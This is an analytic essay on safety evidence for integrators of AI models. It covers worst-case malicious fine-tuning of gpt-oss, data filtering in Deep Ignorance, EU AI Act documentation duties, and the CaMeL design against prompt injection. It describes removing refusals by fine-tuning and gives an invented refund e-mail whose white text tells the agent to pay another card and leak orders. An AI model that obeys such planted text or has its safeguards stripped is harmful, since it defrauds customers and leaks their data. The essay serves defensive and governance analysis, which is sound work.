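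Unlike a rented model, open weights let an integrator keep the exact version it tested for as long as it likes and rerun any test without asking permission. But it loses the notice entry in its contract, because the developer doesn't know the integrator is using the model and so can't notify it when a claim turns out to be wrong.

The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap holds, dangerous abilities that providers of closed models now control with filters and account bans will soon appear in open-weight models, which anyone can run without those safeguards.

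*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the UK's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety. The MPs call for stronger safeguards for such releases, safety evidence before release, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. A power to halt comes too late once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, so the safety of open models depends almost entirely on the evidence before release. The committee also notes that most advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside British jurisdiction. A British rule might therefore be easier to enforce against companies that build on an open model than against the developer who published it. The recommendations are not law, and the UK has no legislation for frontier AI safety.

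Testing open models before release can be useful even though criminals can remove the safety features, sometimes in minutes, because a developer can remove them too and test the resulting model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a common argument that such testing is pointless, since criminals will run a different model from the one that the evaluators tested, and disagrees with it.

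### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tested how malicious fine-tuning could change its open-weight gpt-oss models before it released them in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) says that a rigorous assessment of an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which used a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b.

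The researchers played the part of an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own internal training methods. Further training brought the refusal rate close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in hacking, giving it a terminal.

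One of the biology tests consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it always refused, so testing only that version would have produced a perfect safety result. The modified model beat human experts, who score about 20 percent. However, it still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built training data specifically for that skill.

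The researchers also compared the model with models that were already available. Their main reference was OpenAI's closed model o3, because OpenAI had judged it to be below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

| Domain | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open models | Effect of the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, often by little | Large, partly because refusals disappeared |
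| Biology, tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser | Varied by test |
| Hacking | Equal or worse on every test | Not compared | Within the margin of error |

The hacking version gained little because the original had no refusals to remove on those tasks. Most of its failures were general, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. None of the models, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level ones. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but much less so for an intruder trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

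OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either domain, and the company released the weights. The resulting claim is a good example for others to follow because it accounts for further modification. The claim is roughly that the model stays below a given threshold even after an attacker with a specified budget and methods has trained it further. A customer who fine-tunes the model on refund e-mails changes it far less than the claim already allows for.

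Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they might have underestimated the danger, because their training dataset was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes those models look less capable than they are. This makes gpt-oss look more capable by comparison, so it doesn't weaken the conclusion that the release added little.

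A more serious difficulty is that the claim may go out of date. It describes what an attacker could do in August 2025, and scaffolds and methods of producing training data have improved since then. If the claim no longer holds, OpenAI can withdraw it but can't recall the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

Comparison with existing models also has a weakness, as Wallace and colleagues themselves point out. If each developer shows only that its release adds a little to what people can already download, a series of small steps could make open models dangerous without any single release failing the test. They therefore want developers to assess absolute risk as well. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* criticizes a developer's release test of this sort as a moving target that depends on internal frameworks and has no external oversight. The essay adds that DeepSeek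 and Alibaba followed within weeks with open models of similar capability and no comparable evaluations. SecureBio's involvement only partly answers the complaint about oversight, because an outside group that helps run tests cannot stop a release.

None of this helps the shop with its ordinary risks, such as a fine-tuned gpt-oss that obeys instructions hidden in a delivery note.

### Deep Ignorance

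The gpt-oss study measured how far an attacker could get. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make the attacker's job harder by removing dangerous material from the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two terms related to biological threats. The strong filter dropped every flagged document, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the text collection. A weaker version used a small classifier during the last stage of training to review the flagged documents and restore the ones it judged harmless, removing about 5 percent of that stage's documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training, and the models did no worse on unrelated general knowledge.

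The researchers then attacked the models by training them on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Safeguards added after the main training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such an attack, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance for 10,000 steps. The attack was small relative to the original training, with about one token for every 1,800, and took 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands, but argue that good data would be harder to get than the extra training. The public dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

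Their test of harmless fine-tuning matters more to an integrator. They trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working under the same treatment. It makes sense that filtering survived harmless fine-tuning when the refusals Qi and colleagues tested did not. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use it, so a little further training can undo it. A filtered model never learned the dangerous facts, and Wikipedia articles on other subjects don't supply them.

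However, the filter only limits the knowledge stored in the model. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A scaffold that searches the web or a document store could supply the missing knowledge in the same way. The claim about the model would still be true, but the finished system could do what the claim seemed to exclude.

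O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could read the paper directly, so the model would add little. This is a fair reply when one passage contains the whole answer, as in their test, but it is weaker for an agent that finds dozens of papers and works out how they fit together. Adding circuit breaking helped the filtered models resist when the researchers supplied the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied documents. A provider that hosts its own model could block both routes, but nobody can do so for an open model.

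OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss. It found no substantial effect when it compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability and had not had its data reduced. This is compatible with the *Deep Ignorance* result, because halving the number of documents on a subject still leaves a large model plenty to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* filter was designed to remove all of them and also discarded a good deal of harmless text. The models in the two studies also differed greatly in size, so comparing the results can't show how thorough a filter for a large model would have to be.

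Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies. Models that other researchers trained on data filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data. This limit matters more for the refund agent, because a provider could perhaps use filtering to promise that a model lacks certain facts about viruses and that customization won't bring them back, but not to promise that the model won't mislead customers.

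Even the claim about viruses needs further work. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, had no chat training and answered mainly multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so the researchers built stricter versions. They also say a different attack might succeed where theirs failed.

### A contract for the customized refund agent

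Suppose the shop decides to fine-tune the model through the provider's service. The contract must specify what the shop may change, which tests must be repeated and who runs them. The limits below are invented.

| Entry | Term | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Up to 5,000 of the shop's e-mails and replies, with names and addresses removed and no reply that misled a customer; the provider's standard training settings | Shop selects and checks; provider screens |
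| Claims that survive | Inability claims that the provider has already tested on modified versions of this model | Provider lists them |
| Claims that lapse | Every behavioural rate, until somebody measures it again | – |
| Refusals | The provider's private set of harmful requests, before and after; no single category may rise by more than one percentage point | Provider |
| Planted instructions | 2,000 tests on each version, with the shop's instructions and tools; the rate may rise by at most one point | Shop, or a tester it hires |
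| Honesty on other subjects | The same questions in plain chat and inside refund e-mails | Provider runs the first set, shop the second |
| Filter | Texts that fool the new model | Security vendor |
| Refund limit | Automated tests, only if the tools or the code change | Contractor |
| Validity conditions | This fine-tuned version only; a new base version or new training data restarts the tests | Shop keeps the record |
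| Notice | Provider gives 90 days' warning before it retires the base version; shop tells the vendor before launch | Both |

The provider runs the refusal tests because it holds the harmful requests and has good reason not to share them. The shop runs the tests that depend on its own instructions and tools, which the provider has never seen. They split the honesty test in response to the conditional misalignment findings, since a fault from the shop's data would be most likely to appear in text that resembles that data.

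The vendor must recheck its filter with the fine-tuned model, even though the filter hasn't changed and its 95 percent figure is still correct. The shop depends on the filter and the model not failing on the same texts, and fine-tuning may have changed which texts the model fails on. If the provider uses a probe that reads the model's internal numbers, it must recheck the probe too, because fine-tuning changes those numbers.

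Larger tests can detect smaller changes. A screen of 200 harmful requests would easily detect a change like the one from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, which means an expected 64 or so harmful answers instead of 11. It would miss a rise from 1 to 2 percent, which means four harmful answers instead of two. To detect that rise reliably, the tester needs roughly 2,000 requests for each version. For a shop that faces four planted instructions a month, the same rise means that about one more planted instruction succeeds every two years, so the shop might reasonably pay for a smaller test and accept a looser limit.

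If the shop instead fine-tunes an open model on its own computers, it takes on all of the provider's tasks in the right-hand column. It would need to hire someone who has a set of harmful requests to test the model with, and to supply any filters and monitoring that the provider's service had included. The contractor's refund limit would still apply, since it doesn't depend on the model's weights.

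The shop may not need to fine-tune. It could put the refund policy and a dozen good replies into the standing instructions, which costs a little more per request but leaves the weights as the provider tested them. The shop would still have to test the new instructions, but the provider's refusal results would be much more likely to apply than after fine-tuning.

### Exempting small changes

Retesting after every small edit is expensive, and integrators who find a rule requiring it unreasonable will probably ignore it. An exemption for minor changes would be useful, but "minor" is hard to define. Dataset size and training cost are poor measures, since fine-tuning on ten examples, for 20 cents, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Harmless training data doesn't guarantee that a change is minor either. Legal thresholds for modifiers, such as the EU's, determine who takes on a provider's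 duties, not whether the model's behaviour has changed.

An adapter is a small set of additional weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. Its size is no reason to assume that it can't remove a safeguard, since an adapter can be large enough to add one. *Deep Ignorance* used adapters to install a safeguard called circuit breaking, and also ran half of its fine-tuning attacks with adapters.

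Unlike fine-tuning, compression need not involve new examples, so it is less likely to teach the model bad behavior. It stores the weights less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This rounding can still change borderline decisions to refuse or comply, and an integrator can't know how many without testing. A short retest that compares the original and compressed models on the same requests would be a reasonable substitute for the full one.

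A provider could also earn an exemption for a whole class of changes. It might fix the training settings, fine-tune the model on 50 different customers' service e-mails and publish how much each resulting model changed. If all 50 stayed within the contract's limits, the provider could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 6 percent of similar jobs would exceed them. Another shop with similar data could then run only the quick screen. The work of Zhang and colleagues might eventually help decide which data counts as similar, by comparing how different datasets shift the model's activations. Until then a person would have to judge, and a batch of e-mails containing those false refund deadlines should not qualify.

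## The EU AI Act: what model providers must tell those who build on their models

So far, the shop has had to bargain for every term in its contracts, usually with a much larger provider. In the European Union, the law supplies some of those terms. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, places separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models and companies that build systems with them. It also requires the model makers to give the builders information.

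The Act calls both kinds of company "providers", one of a model and the other of a system. The shop had an agent built and uses it under its own name, so it is probably a system provider under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. "Integrator" is still the clearer word for its role.

### Documentation for integrators

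The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model provider to prepare two sets of documents. The first must describe how the provider trained and tested the model and give the evaluation results. The provider must hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The second must give integrators "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own legal duties.

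*Annex XII* of the Act sets the minimum contents, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* puts in plainer words. The integrator has to receive:

- the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, and the acceptable use policy;
- the release date and the ways the provider distributes the model;
- how the model interacts with outside hardware and software;
- its architecture, number of parameters (the weights), and input and output formats;
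- the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the provider selected them.

A contractor could use this information to connect the model to the shop's order database, but not to estimate how often the refund agent would go wrong. The list contains no error rates and no conditions under which a test result holds. The broader standard might require some of these details, since it is hard to understand a model's limitations without knowing how often it obeys planted instructions. But the Act doesn't explicitly require them, and it lets the provider protect trade secrets.

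A developer that releases its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare either set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. A technically skilled integrator loses fairly little from this exemption because it can test the weights itself, but an integrator without those skills may have neither documents nor test results.

Providers must keep the documents up to date, but "a model" has a much broader meaning in the law than in the shop's contract. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider could retrain the model to refuse requests differently and legally still be selling the same model, even though the shop's behavioural figures would need to be measured again.

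### Cooperation on high-risk systems

Article 25 goes further than Article 53, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include AI used in recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a system that used the same model to sort job applications probably would be.

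The integrator of a high-risk system and its suppliers must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the integrator needs to comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Article 25* shows that the July 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of supplies this duty covers. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not extend to suppliers of open-source general-purpose models.

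The Article's most useful list covers a different case, in which somebody turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one or substantially modifies one that is already high-risk. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give targeted access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. An integrator that rents a bare model gets no such list and has to negotiate what its agreement will contain.

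None of these rules apply yet. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and national preparations.

When the rules do apply, it may be hard to establish which companies should have contracts with each other. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a recruitment agent that combines several models and calls outside web services while it runs. The integrator may have a contract only with the company that sold it the agent, and may not know which models the agent uses. The makers of those models may not know that anyone uses them for recruitment.

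Schnurr proposes passing information along existing contracts, with each supplier getting what it needs from its own suppliers. This is practical, but Schnurr would also limit the legal duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the integrator for the high-risk system. Without such a contract, the model's maker might have no duty to inform the integrator, even though it knows the most about the model. Schnurr concedes that the Article largely leaves out exchanges further up the chain. Several companies, including Microsoft, supported or contributed input to the series in which the paper appeared, though the conclusions are Schnurr's own.

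### Models with systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the products that companies build on the model. The York paper has a separate module about the model for much the same reason.

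The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold. It must also evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

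A provider can contest the classification by showing that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, which is in effect an inability claim. The Commission doesn't accept a safeguard claim as grounds for exemption, because it regards safeguards as a way of managing a risk that still exists. I think this is right, since an integrator with access to the weights might remove the safeguards.

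### When a modifier becomes the provider

An integrator that modifies a model may take on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. The shop fine-tunes all the model's weights on 5,000 e-mail-and-reply pairs of 400 tokens each, going through the set three times.

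| Training | Tokens processed | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| One-third threshold | 6.7 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Shop's fine-tuning | 6 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The shop is below the threshold by a factor of about 1.1 million. It would need more than five billion pairs of e-mails to cross the threshold with three passes. If the provider keeps the original figure secret and the shop can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, which would barely change the result here.

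Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by training it on ten examples, which would take one five-hundredth of the shop's compute. Someone who strips the refusals from a model with dangerous knowledge could therefore significantly change its systemic risk and still fall far below the threshold. The Commission can still act in such a case, because it treats the threshold as only indicative and promises to assess each case separately, but an integrator reading the guidelines will look at the threshold first.

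The Commission chose a high threshold based on compute because compute is fairly easy to estimate and because imposing full duties on every company that fine-tunes a model would be a heavy burden. It admits that few modifications currently meet the threshold and says it may change its approach. It also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, as OpenAI tried to do by attacking gpt-oss before releasing it. I think this division of work is sensible for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't address the shop's worry that fine-tuning has made its agent less honest with customers, because neither company has a clear legal duty to test for that.

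When changes to an ordinary general-purpose model cross the threshold, the modifier has to document only those changes and the new data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

Fine-tuning through a provider's service may be treated differently. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control of the weights may be a factor in deciding who made the modification. Since the provider keeps the weights, regulators might treat the shop's customized model as the provider's. The provider would then have to keep its documentation current for that version too, which would help the shop considerably.

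### Model reports under the Code of Practice

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its Safety and Security chapter covers only systemic risk. Before release, a company that has signed the code sends the AI Office a Model Report, which describes its risk assessment and safeguards and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

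OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it meets these commitments. OpenAI promises to update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is needed. It will skip the update if

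- the model's capabilities have not materially changed;
- it plans to release a more capable model within a month; or
- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the Code.

The last exception lets a company rely on its work on an earlier model. Broadly, the Code allows this if the company foresees no materially different route to harm, finds no higher scores on quick capability tests and knows of no other difference that would increase the risk. Companies can then avoid repeating expensive work on nearly identical models, but the exception can fail when the tests miss an important difference. Anthropic's comparison of Claude Mythos 5 with Opus 4.8 gave no indication of how differently the two would behave in AISI's simulated challenges. Although that comparison was not the Code's test, the Code's test could miss a difference in the same way.

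OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, so an integrator shouldn't read a published score as an upper limit. It also records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk may no longer hold. A contract needs validity conditions like these, but the framework doesn't promise to give them to customers or to tell customers when one occurs.

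The framework also sets a high threshold for systemic risk. OpenAI's examples are a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A model update could therefore double the number of wrongly paid refunds in every shop that uses the model without triggering a new Model Report.

An integrator can read this framework, OpenAI's system cards and the Annex XII documentation, but it has no right to see the full Model Report or the technical documentation that the provider keeps for the AI Office.

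California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, also relies on public disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes its approach as trusting frontier companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies power to verify what the companies say. SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. OpenAI uses the same document to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, so a shop in California can read the same summary as one in Paris. But SB 53 is about catastrophic risk and has no counterpart to Annex XII, which lists the separate documentation that providers must give integrators.

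### Enforcement in December 2026

The duties for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model, order a recall, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The July amendments left Article 53 unchanged, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the delay for high-risk systems covers only the chapter that contains Article 25.

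Integrators can also complain to the AI Office about a model provider. The refund shop would have a strong complaint if it never received the Annex XII documentation, but a much weaker one about a missing error rate, because the Act doesn't clearly require the provider to supply it.

The amendments also widened the AI Office's supervision of systems by giving it sole authority, with some exceptions, when the same corporate group makes both the system and its model. An agent that OpenAI builds on its own model normally has one supervisor. For the refund agent, the AI Office supervises the model's provider and a national authority supervises the shop. If the agent leaks an address because the model and the filter both missed the same hidden instruction, the two authorities would have to combine their evidence to find out why.

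### The refund agent's contract under the Act

The table compares the terms the shop wants with what the law gives it, assuming that the model poses systemic risk and the agent is not high-risk.

| Contract term | What the shop receives | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, permitted uses, technical interfaces | Annex XII documentation | Supplied |
| Capabilities and limitations | A description, with no required figures | Partly supplied |
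| How often the model obeys planted instructions | A figure if the provider chooses to publish one, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra | Missing from the legal minimum |
| Tools, session length and instructions behind that figure | Whatever the provider publishes | Missing from the legal minimum |
| Full evaluation results | Perhaps a summary; the AI Office can request the rest | Confidential |
| Conditions that would undermine the provider's safety argument | Perhaps a summary | Confidential |
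| Warning before a version change | Updated documentation, with no notice period | Missing |
| Notice of a serious incident | Nothing directly; the provider reports to the authorities | Missing |
| Retesting after fine-tuning on 5,000 e-mails | No clear right to it | Missing |
| The filter's detection rate | Nothing, because Article 25 doesn't apply | Missing |

The shop can ask for the missing terms in a private contract, and a provider that wants its business may agree. The confidential ones are harder to get, even from a willing provider.

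### What confidentiality should cover

The Act protects trade secrets in the documentation for integrators, and authorities must keep what they receive confidential. Article 25 has a similar protection, but as worded it does not cover the paragraph on written agreements with suppliers. Schnurr points to a recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, that extends the protection to them. Providers also have a safety reason for secrecy, since publishing the texts that fool a model would help attackers.

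These are good reasons to withhold evidence, but weaker reasons to withhold the claim. The provider could tell the shop, without revealing any tests, that its model obeys fewer than 1 percent of planted instructions in sessions of up to 50 steps. To run its agent safely, the shop has to act on the guarantee, the assumptions, the validity conditions and the notice. Only the confidence entry depends on material the provider may need to keep secret.

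For sensitive material, Schnurr suggests having a trusted third party check the evidence and keep it confidential. An evaluator could read the provider's test transcripts and confirm the rate to the shop. This arrangement needs only a contract. Schnurr also considers sending the evidence to a regulator, but the Act frames the duty as owed to the integrator, so regulators would first have to explain when this would satisfy it. The AI Office may draft voluntary model terms for high-risk systems. If those terms include a third-party check and the model provider is willing to sign, the shop could copy them for its refund agent.

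## CaMeL: arguing safety from an agent's permissions instead of its behaviour

The law doesn't oblige a model provider to tell the refund shop how often its model obeys planted instructions. The shop could do without that figure if its own software limited the harm a fooled model could do. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach with a system called CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). They assume that a model reading untrusted text will sometimes obey an attacker, and they base their safety argument on what the surrounding software then allows the model to do.

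### Prompt injection, least privilege and information flow

Prompt injection hides instructions in text that an agent will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. Training helps, but attackers can keep rewording their instructions, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls the problem "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs".

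Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that each part of a system should get only the access its job requires. The refund agent needs to be able to refund the card that paid for an order, not to pay any card it chooses. A password or access key often can't express this limit. As OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions it is authorized to take there.

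Information-flow control is a finer tool. The software attaches labels to each piece of data, carries them along as the data moves, and checks them before anything consequential happens. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label records who could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When a program combines two values x and y, the labels combine too:

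writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose only Ana and the shop may read Ana's order, and only Ben and the shop may read Ben's. Then only the shop may read a message that quotes both orders, so the software would refuse to send it to either customer.

These labels support an enforcement claim, such as "no refund goes to a card number that came from an e-mail". Although a single counterexample would refute this claim, establishing it doesn't require sampling attacks, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. A behavioural claim about how often the model ignores planted instructions would require such sampling.

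### How CaMeL runs a task

CaMeL builds on a pattern Simon Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans and a second model reads. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the design in detail. A task runs as follows.

1. A planning model (the "privileged" model) receives the trusted request and the list of tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, before it has seen any outside data.
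2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. Where a step requires understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planner never reads it.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value that the program computes from other values inherits their sources.
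5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their labels. The policy returns "allow" or "deny", with a reason.

Separating the two models protects the control flow, meaning which tools run and in what order. It doesn't protect the data flow, because a fooled reader can still return a false value that the plan then uses. The labels and policies are meant to protect the data flow.

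### A refund e-mail with a hidden instruction

The following plan for a refund agent is an invented example, since none of these sources contains one. The shop's standing request is to handle the incoming e-mail under the refund policy. The shop identifies the customer from the sender's address, which mail servers can authenticate.

```
order  = find_order(customer_id)
reason = ask_quarantined(email, choose_from=["broken", "late", "unwanted", "other"])
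if refund_policy_allows(order.date, reason):
    refund(order.card, order.amount)
    send_email(order.email, "We have refunded your order.")
```

A customer e-mails to say that a kettle arrived cracked. Below the complaint, the e-mail contains instructions in white text for the assistant to send $95 to a different card and forward the last ten orders to an outside address.

This text never reaches the planner. The quarantined model reads it and may be completely misled, but it has no tool for paying or sending anything, and its answer must be one of four words. The program contains no step that forwards orders, and the interpreter issues the refund to the card in the payment record. The hidden instruction fails at the second line of the program, before any policy has to block an action.

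The policies matter when the plan needs a detail from the e-mail. Suppose the shop lets customers whose cards have expired name a new one, so that the plan contains

```
card = ask_quarantined(email, "new card number")
refund(card, order.amount)
```

Now the attacker only has to get the quarantined model to return the wrong number. The interpreter labels that number as coming from the e-mail. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule that allows a payment only if neither the recipient nor the amount derives from an untrusted source. The interpreter applies this rule and blocks the payment.

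An honest customer with an expired card gets the same refusal, because the check depends on where the number came from and the two e-mails have the same origin. A member of staff has to handle both e-mails.

The delivery note that falsely claims support has approved a refund is harder to block. If the plan asks the quarantined model whether support approved one, the answer will be "yes", and the program will take the branch that pays. The card and the amount both come from the payment record, so the payment rule is satisfied. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a machine-checked analysis of two-model agents, finds that labels that track data flow but ignore control flow are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode that also tracks the conditions a step depends on. In that mode the interpreter would refuse this refund, but it would also refuse most others, because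 most refunds depend on what a customer wrote.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee for the refund agent is that outside text cannot add a tool call to the plan, and that no call runs if its arguments carry labels the policy forbids. Outside text can still determine which branch of the plan runs and supply any value the policy leaves open. The guarantee depends on five assumptions.

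| Assumption | What the shop and its contractor must ensure | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The interpreter is correct | Labels survive every operation in the program | Joining two pieces of text loses a label |
| The labels are complete | Every field that an outsider can write counts as untrusted | Someone labels the whole order record as trusted, delivery note included |
| The policy is sound | Every tool that pays, sends or changes something has a rule | The contractor adds a tool and forgets the rule |
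| The user is honest | The planner receives only the shop's own request | The contractor pastes the customer's e-mail into the request |
| The plan is sensible | Somebody reviews or tests the plans | The planner misreads the refund policy |

The interpreter has already failed in small ways. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that putting an untrusted value inside a text string made the value trusted. They also found that steps a program skips can leak information. For example, a flag might start as "yes" and change to "no" only when a customer's balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never touches the flag, so the interpreter never marks it as secret. An e-mail sent only when the flag is "yes" then reveals that the balance is high. The third flaw was in the loop that retries a failed plan, which runs outside the interpreter's tracking and can leak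 a secret one bit at a time.

An attacker could exploit the second leak only if the planner wrote a program of that shape, which seems unlikely for refunds. The string fault is more worrying because programs join text constantly. CaMeL's tracking also hasn't been proved sound, and Debenedetti and colleagues called formalization a crucial direction for further work. Until there is a proof, "guaranteed" means that the design would hold if the code matched it.

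Labels are the assumption an integrator is most likely to get wrong. When Costa and colleagues at Microsoft tested their own system on a benchmark, they marked as untrusted every kind of field that any of the benchmark's attacks used. This gave them a clean baseline, but the labels matched the attacks from the start. A shop has no list of future attacks, so it has to work out who can write to each database field.

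The assumption that the user is honest may not hold in customer service. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that users paste in text prepared by attackers, and they propose screening the first message. A simpler remedy for the refund agent is for the shop to treat itself as the user and every customer's message as data.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. Researchers run the tasks with and without planted instructions and count how many tasks the agent finishes and how many attacks succeed.

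CaMeL solves 77 percent of the tasks, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), while Tallam and Miller cite an older figure of 67 percent. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded two successful injections. One was in a hotel review. The agent quoted the review to the user, and the benchmark's text-matching counted the quotation as a success for the attacker. In the other, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said to pay, and Debenedetti and colleagues place that case outside their threat model.

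Other researchers have rerun CaMeL with different models, and it finished far fewer tasks.

| Test | Model | Ordinary tasks finished | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all four settings | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 of 97 (51%) | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 231 |
| The same | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 (37.5%) | 0 of 357 |
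| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
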